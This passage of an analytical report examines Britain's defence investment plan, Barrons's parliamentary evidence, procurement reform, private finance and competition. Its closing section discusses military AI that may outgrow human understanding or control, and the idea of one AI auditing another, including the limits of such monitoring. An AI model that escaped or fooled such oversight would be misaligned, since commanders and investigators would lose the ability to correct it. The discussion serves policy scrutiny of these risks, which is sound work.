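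The 2030 date comes from government and NATO warnings, not from Barrons. Starmer has said that Russia could attack NATO by then, and Healey cited a British intelligence assessment to the same effect. The plan repeats a NATO warning that Russia could be ready to use force against the alliance by the end of the decade. These warnings all describe what Russia could do. Barrons usually treats war as a possibility too, and told MPs that it "may start in 2030". But a week later he told the peers that Britain would be ready five years after the fight was "likely to have started", which is a stronger claim about the risk of war than anything he cited supports.

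But Barrons wants to deter a war, and even a modest chance of one could justify spending more, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. A stronger objection comes from his own evidence in June 2025, when he said that a mobilised NATO "massively over-faces Russia". If so, the danger in 2030 depends on the whole alliance, including Germany and Poland, which are spending heavily. He answers that the alliance is more vulnerable when it has not mobilised and has less American support, and that Britain has promised forces to NATO that will not be ready in time.

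Closing the gap in the plan would still not make Britain safe by Barrons's standards. He described the plan as the visible half of an iceberg. It includes £790 million for air and missile defence at home and at overseas bases, but he estimated that even a basic missile shield for Britain would cost perhaps £80 billion over ten years. He also counted £60-80 billion of neglected airfields, ports, housing and other infrastructure, most of it outside the plan. These are his own rough estimates, but they are far larger than the £13 billion or £15 billion being argued over.

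Barrons told MPs that forces must keep improving at the pace their opponents set, "probably Russia" in the near term and "definitely China" in the medium term. He worries less about a Chinese attack than about Chinese exports. He told the peers that China's AI and missile technology will "flood other parts of the world because it will be good and cheap". British forces could then face advanced Chinese weapons when fighting another country.

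The two threats require different procurement priorities. Preparing for a possible war in 2030 favours buying what industry can deliver within four years. Barrons cites China to justify the new fighter with Italy and Japan, which he hopes will give Britain an edge into the 2050s. He told MPs in 2025 that the programme could not go any faster. The plan gives the fighter £8.6 billion over four years, considerably more than all the autonomous systems combined. Barrons would say that Britain needs both kinds of equipment. But if cheap missiles are going to be good and widely available, there is also reason to doubt the value of expensive aircraft, and he has not explained how to divide a limited budget between the two.

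Barrons's emphasis has changed since the review came out. In June 2025 he left open when Russia might become a threat. He said Britain was in a "reasonable place" if that was not before the 2030s, but would have to co-ordinate with its allies if it was 2030 or sooner. He already thought it possible, "even likely", that events would force the government to speed up, and mentioned a German intelligence chief's warning about 2029. He said very little about China, and discussed the Indo-Pacific mainly as a region where Britain should not regularly station ships, tanks and aircraft. By July 2026 he was treating 2030 as the deadline and China as the technical standard.

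### Had the reviewers called it affordable?

Several MPs thought Barrons was now attacking a plan he had helped to cost. Alex Baker reminded him that he had told her the review was a costed plan. She said he could not "have it both ways" if he also believed there was too little money. Dhesi, playing devil's advocate, said Barrons had been part of the government's team.

Barrons said he would "totally reject" this. He said the reviewers had answered two questions: what Britain needed to do to fix its defences, and what it would get for the money on offer. The review was a costed plan for delivery over ten years, and he said this remained "broadly the case", but Britain now needed the result sooner.

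The record supports much of this, and Barrons gave the warning before the plan disappointed him. In June 2025 he told MPs that the programme was affordable over nine years on the government's spending profile, and in the same answer that going faster would mean finding "more money sooner". The reviewers also wrote in their preface that it might be necessary to speed up.

Barrons says the programme was affordable over ten years but short of money in the first four, because the bills arrived before the budget rose. The reviewers knew there would be no new money for two years and only "a dribble more" for the rest of the Parliament, he says, so the gap that officials found in August 2025 "was not a surprise". But he also says officials had by then added items and moved others forward, so it is unclear how much of the gap was in the review from the start. If he expected a large gap, "affordable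 over the nine years" was accurate but left out an early shortfall that MPs would have wanted to know about.

He has also changed how he describes the result. In June 2025 he said the spending profile would give Britain "a very transformed and pretty complete answer" in nine or ten years. In July 2026 he said the same programme would bring it to "a minimal place" by about 2035. A closer threat is a good reason to want the forces ready earlier, but it does not fully explain why he now describes the forces promised for 2035 as minimal rather than nearly complete.

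The government replies that it is funding the review and will spend more later. In the plan, Jarvis blames his predecessors for an underfunded and overcommitted programme, and says spending will reach 2.7% of GDP, the highest level in thirty years. Ministers promise 3% in the next Parliament and 3.5% by 2035, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) describes the plan as "deliberately scalable", so that it can do more if more money arrives. None of this answers Barrons's point about timing. The MOD repeats NATO's warning about the end of the decade, but promises only that by 2030 the force will be "beginning to increase its warfighting readiness".

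## Whether buying has become faster, and the objections

The MOD brought segmented procurement into force on 1 April 2026, three months before it published the investment plan. It wants to cut the time to contract by two thirds, which restates the review's targets of going from six years to two for major platforms and from three years to one for upgrades. In October Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director, still described cutting major programmes' timings by two thirds as an aim.

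By December 2026, only the fast tier, with its three-month limit, had run long enough to be judged. A frigate or tank programme that entered the new process on the first day has until April 2028 to reach a contract, and an upgrade has until April 2027.

### Early results from small contracts

Pearce and three colleagues described their progress on 17 June, in evidence for the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *SDR implementation* (2026). Robertson, the review's lead author, chairs that committee and was questioning the official who has to carry the review out. Jim Carter, who runs the commercial side of Pearce's group, said officials were already applying the three tiers to live programmes. The MOD had also launched six "pathways", which guide staff through common types of purchase such as digital services or orders from small firms. More than 70% of procurements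 in May used one. That figure measures how widely officials use the pathways, but not whether they buy any faster.

Most of the measured times come from a small team called Commercial X. Pearce described it as a "skunkworks" that the MOD had freed from the usual rules and allowed to sign digital contracts worth up to £50 million. By June it had signed about 940 contracts, two thirds of them with small and medium-sized firms. The contracts took 54 days on average, and those signed this year took 44. The pathway for simple purchases averages about 60 days.

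These times are well inside the three-month limit. But Carter said Commercial X had been building up for "a year or two", so it was at work before the April rules. Its record is good evidence that a team with permission can buy software quickly, but weaker evidence that the reform has sped up anyone else. Carter also did not say how long similar contracts used to take.

He also gave two weapons as examples. The MOD took five months to sign the contract for DragonFire, a laser for shooting down drones and missiles, and expects to put it on a Type 45 destroyer in 2027, five years early. The five months exclude the years scientists and companies had already spent developing the laser. Skyhammer, an anti-drone system from the young British company Cambridge Aerospace, is a better example for Barrons's case, because the MOD bought and fielded it within four weeks in April 2026. Those four weeks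 include the time until someone could use it, which the review's targets mostly leave out.

A country can buy equipment quickly and still buy little of it. Baroness Fraser, a member of the committee, said she understood that Britain had bought 3,000 drones since 2024, while Ukraine was using 200,000 a month. Pearce answered that Britain had risen from nowhere to fourth in the world for drone production and innovation, mainly through its work for Ukraine.

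When asked about performance indicators, he said he did not yet have them in place to his satisfaction, and that the system he was introducing usually takes a year or more to become established. His group had completed 15 of the 17 actions due from it under the review, but publishing a strategy, for example, can count as an action.

Pearce also disputes that the MOD was especially bad at procurement in the first place. He compared its 60 largest projects with an international dataset of megaprojects by the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. In that dataset, fewer than half of projects meet their budget, 8.5% meet both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits. Pearce put the MOD's figures at 68%, 45% and 43%. He did not say how many of the 60 had finished, or whether the MOD had measured them against their original targets. The MOD repeatedly moved the dates for Ajax, and a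 project measured against revised dates could count as on time despite finishing years later than first planned.

### Barrons's verdict and his deadline

Barrons told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee on 14 July that "the thinking is quite good; the action so far is pretty poor." He said the MOD had enacted "almost none" of the changes to procurement because the investment plan had come out so late. Carter's evidence a month earlier suggests that this was too sweeping, at least about the rules. Barrons's criticism was better supported in the case of UK Defence Innovation, which still had no director-general in mid-July.

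He said the MOD's leaders now had a plan and would have to "smash apart" ways of working that had grown up over decades, and that some people would lose their jobs as a result. He gave them a year to show visible signs of reorganisation, and said that if there were none, "we have got the senior leadership wrong".

That gives them until July 2027, longer than he allowed in June 2025, when he expected the reorganisation to be obvious within a few months. The MOD could also pass this test without buying anything faster, because Pearce is merging 14 organisations and 70 boards into one group of 27,000 people, and a new organisation chart would be a visible sign. Lester (2026) suggests a harder standard, that reform should stop old commitments and "incremental compromise" from diluting the plan's priorities. An outsider could check that only by seeing where the money went.

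The senior leadership has also become harder to identify. Wes Streeting is the third defence secretary of 2026, after Healey and Jarvis. Healey resigned because the Treasury would not offer enough for defence, and he now runs the Treasury. According to The Straits Times' *Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks private finance* (2026), the government is still putting off explaining how it will cover the investment plan's shortfall. On 1 December Streeting promised to replace a "complacent peacetime model" of procurement, 18 months after the government accepted a review that recommended doing so.

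The committee that heard Barrons in July reached a similar view. Its report, *Ready for action in 1,000 days?*, came out on 11 November, and its title refers to the defence secretary's warning that Britain must be ready to fight or deter an attack in under three years. Forces News' *Want to be ready for war in 1,000 days?* reports that the peers welcomed the MOD's acceptance that it must change, but said it had to change faster. They asked for quicker procurement, more willingness to take risks with new technology, easier access for small firms and a clear multi-year pipeline of orders. They also wanted enough industrial capacity to produce and adapt uncrewed systems during a war. Barrons and Robertson had told them much of this, so the report is not wholly independent evidence for his case.

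The 1,000 days also leave little time for the slowest tier to contribute. If the MOD started a new ship programme now and met its two-year target exactly, it would sign the contract with about 270 days left to build the ship. An upgrade signed after a year would leave about 635 days. Any new equipment the forces have by the end of the 1,000 days will have to come from the two faster tiers or from contracts the MOD has already signed.

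### Copying the way Britain buys for Ukraine

The best evidence that the MOD can buy quickly is what it does for Ukraine. Barrons explained to the peers that Taskforce Kindred has money ready. When the Ukrainians have a problem, the taskforce defines it for industry, companies offer solutions as fast as they can, and the MOD buys and delivers the best ones. A purchase therefore takes as long as finding the product on the market or making it. The Army's Task Force RAPSTONE tries to do the same, and the Navy and Air Force have their own versions.

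Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly, who helped set up Kindred's work, told the International Relations and Defence Committee that the same teams buy for Ukraine and for Britain. They may work at "breakneck speed" on a Ukrainian order one day and slowly on a British one the next. She blamed spending controls and process for the difference. This supports Barrons's diagnosis, since it means the MOD already has people who can buy quickly.

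But Reilly also said that a country at war worries much less about the safety of its equipment, while the MOD spends a lot of time making sure that equipment is safe for British troops. After soldiers were injured in Ajax, few people would want the MOD to stop doing this. Some of the difference in speed is therefore deliberate, though she did not say how much.

Barrons himself named two limits to copying Kindred. The first is that it cannot buy something like the Dreadnought submarines, which will carry Britain's nuclear missiles. They take almost a generation to build, with one industrial partner, and he expects the arrangement to feel like a "cost-plus" contract, in which the government pays the supplier's costs plus a profit.

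His second limit is that Ukraine uses up what Kindred sends, while a peacetime force would fill warehouses with equipment "that goes out of date the moment you shut the door". He therefore prefers prototypes and production capacity to large stocks of drones.

This is sensible, but harder to pay for than a warehouse of drones. Pearce plans to keep munitions factories open by ordering continuously and stockpiling the output. That suits shells, which age slowly, better than drones. A drone factory would need another source of income in peacetime, such as exports, civilian customers or a payment for standing ready. Britain is still developing an international defence bank, the Multilateral Defence Mechanism, with the Netherlands, Finland, Poland and others to pool and speed up orders. It might help provide the shared commitments that Barrons thinks a munitions factory needs.

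### Money from the City

Barrons thinks faster procurement will work only if the MOD combines it with private capital. He told the peers that if the government wanted £50 billion from the City over four years, "of course that can be found". That sum is more than three times the extra money in the investment plan. He added that the question was what the money was for and on what terms it would be provided.

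Barrons would start with infrastructure and logistics. He said investors like things that resemble what they already finance, including digital networks. The MOD has plenty of such work to offer, including run-down airfields and its 64 data centres. He told the committee that none of the data centres is underground. Investors will also fund new technology, but the risks are different. Most of the £50 billion would therefore not go to the start-ups whose troubles he describes. The investment would help them mainly if the MOD spent the money it saved on their products.

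Barrons himself raised the usual objection, the MOD's deal with the property company Annington Homes. In 1996 the MOD sold Annington about 57,000 service family homes for £1.7 billion and rented them back. In January 2025 it paid about £6 billion to buy back 36,000 of them. Barrons is annoyed that people are "stuck on" this case. He says the City now offers new kinds of deal, in which investors take all the risk of delivering the work because they are confident they can do it better, and the borrowing stays off the government's balance sheet.

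This does not really answer the objection. The MOD lost out in the Annington deal because it gave up the rising value of the homes and went on paying rent, and a promise to take the delivery risk would not have prevented either. Even if the debt is kept off the balance sheet, the MOD still has to make the payments from later budgets. Investors also expect a higher return than the government pays on its own debt. If the difference were two percentage points, £50 billion would cost an extra £1 billion a year, twice what Barrons says the Army needs to move faster with its 20-40-40 mix. Investors would have to be much more efficient than the MOD to make up for that. They might be, since the MOD has maintained its estate badly, but Barrons gave no example of such a deal or its terms.

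He also said that for 2,000 years British governments have gone to the City when they wanted someone to pay for a war. For the last few centuries, they have mostly done so by issuing government debt. That is a precedent for ordinary borrowing, which the Treasury could do more cheaply than any private company if it were willing.

Barrons has an interest in the answer. He told the peers that he has "a foot in both camps", and he co-chairs the defence group of the City's trade association while running a defence consultancy. He is therefore well placed to know what investors would accept, and his claim that the money exists is probably sound. But the MOD needs advice from people with nothing to sell about whether the taxpayer would get a good deal. Cathal Deasy, a Barclays banker quoted in the UK government's *Unlocking private investment to drive UK defence as an engine for growth* (2026),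 also reported "strong appetite" among investors, and he too has clients who would benefit.

The government has moved some way towards Barrons's position since July. On 1 December it published a Defence Finance and Investment Strategy and said that private investors had pledged £16 billion for defence and resilience over the past year. According to Military Technologies' *UK publishes defence finance strategy as private pledges reach £16 billion* (2026), up to £5 billion of that total comes from two state-owned bodies, the National Wealth Fund and the British Business Bank, over four years, and another £1.8 billion is a financing package for Ukraine to buy British-made equipment. The total also includes loans and guarantees to companies.

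The £16 billion in a year is mostly a different kind of money from Barrons's £50 billion over four years, so the two totals are not directly comparable. He wants investors to pay for things the MOD needs, and in July he complained that the MOD had not told the City which parts of the investment plan were open to investors. The MOD says it will set out a pipeline of opportunities from spring 2027, nearly two years after the review. Barrons had already told the House of Commons Defence Committee that capital was impatient and had "started to wander off".

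One part of the strategy does address the difficulty firms have in growing. The investment company Bridgepoint expects to raise at least £500 million for businesses that are too big for start-up funding but are not yet established suppliers. Each would receive between £10 million and £250 million. The MOD will describe the problems it wants solved, and Bridgepoint will choose the companies. This avoids having officials pick winners, but the companies will still need orders.

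### Competition and public money

Barrons wants soldiers and engineers to develop equipment together. Lord Lamont, a former chancellor, put to Pearce the case against this kind of closeness, saying that a buyer who does not keep suppliers at arm's length is under no pressure to get the best value. Pearce agreed that a balance was needed. But he argued that if the MOD cuts every supplier's profit as far as it can, some suppliers will fail or set up elsewhere, and the MOD will not have them when it needs them.

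Carter said that more than half of the MOD's spending already goes to suppliers that face no competitor, partly because only one company can build some equipment, such as submarines. Pearce defended buying from a single firm when it brings the MOD a new idea, because firms would have little reason to offer ideas if the MOD then invited their rivals to bid for the work.

His best answer was Project Brakestop, a competition for a cheap cruise missile. The MOD kept the specification loose, and 25 companies responded, 24 of which it did not know. It cut them to seven and then three, paying them at every step, and within six months had three on a firing range. One of the winners was a Formula 1 company. This is close to what Barrons asks for, and companies still competed, but with prototypes instead of documents. Brakestop does not settle what happens later, when one company has worked with the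 Army for five years and knows its software best. The MOD would then need the common technical standards that the review proposed, and would have to be willing to use them to replace a supplier.

Baroness Hayter, who chairs the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, asked about the misuse of public money. A submission to her inquiry had accepted the move to closer partnership but said it needed stronger democratic oversight and more transparent procurement. Robertson replied that the National Audit Office had become much sharper and that committees in both Houses were watching. He thought there might even be too much scrutiny, because it leads officials to add more checks.

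Those bodies mostly review decisions after they are made, and Commercial X can sign a contract before a committee has arranged a hearing. That is tolerable for small purchases if someone can see afterwards what the MOD bought, why it chose that company and whether the product worked. Pearce has offered to share his performance measures with Parliament once he has them. Until then, MPs and peers have to rely on examples chosen by the people they scrutinise.

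### AI that outgrows its users

Barrons himself raises the last objection to his own case. He compares today's AI to the canvas aircraft of the First World War, whose pilots could not have imagined the F-35. He told the peers that Britain should assume AI will "quite quickly" outgrow people's ability to keep up with it, understand it and possibly control it. He said many of those who build it are "profoundly disturbed" by this.

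His first response is national control. Britain should be able to run its operations without its enemies, and if need be its allies, knowing what it is doing. It could isolate common AI tools behind a firewall or develop its own, which might be worse but good enough. This protects secrets and reduces dependence on foreign companies. It does little about the deeper worry, because a system that nobody understands is no easier to control if it is British.

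His second response is to have one AI audit another. The auditing system would watch the first as it worked, check that it complied with the laws of armed conflict and British values, and keep a record. Investigators could use the record to find out why a system had chosen a target. But Barrons did not say whether the auditor could stop a strike or only report it afterwards. And if people can no longer understand the first system, they may not be able to tell whether the second is judging it correctly. Both could make the same mistake, especially if developers had trained them on similar data. The law requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and it is not obvious that either system would have the information to do that.

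When Lord Fuller asked how anyone would draw back if AI got carried away, Robertson said he did not know, but thought people could recognise the dangers and produce guard-rails. That will be harder if Barrons is right about the pace of competition. He told the same session that rival powers set the pace in a global arms race, and that this would make Britain go "faster than you are comfortable with". Testing an AI system properly takes time, and he did not say what the MOD should do if a rival fielded one before Britain had finished testing its own.
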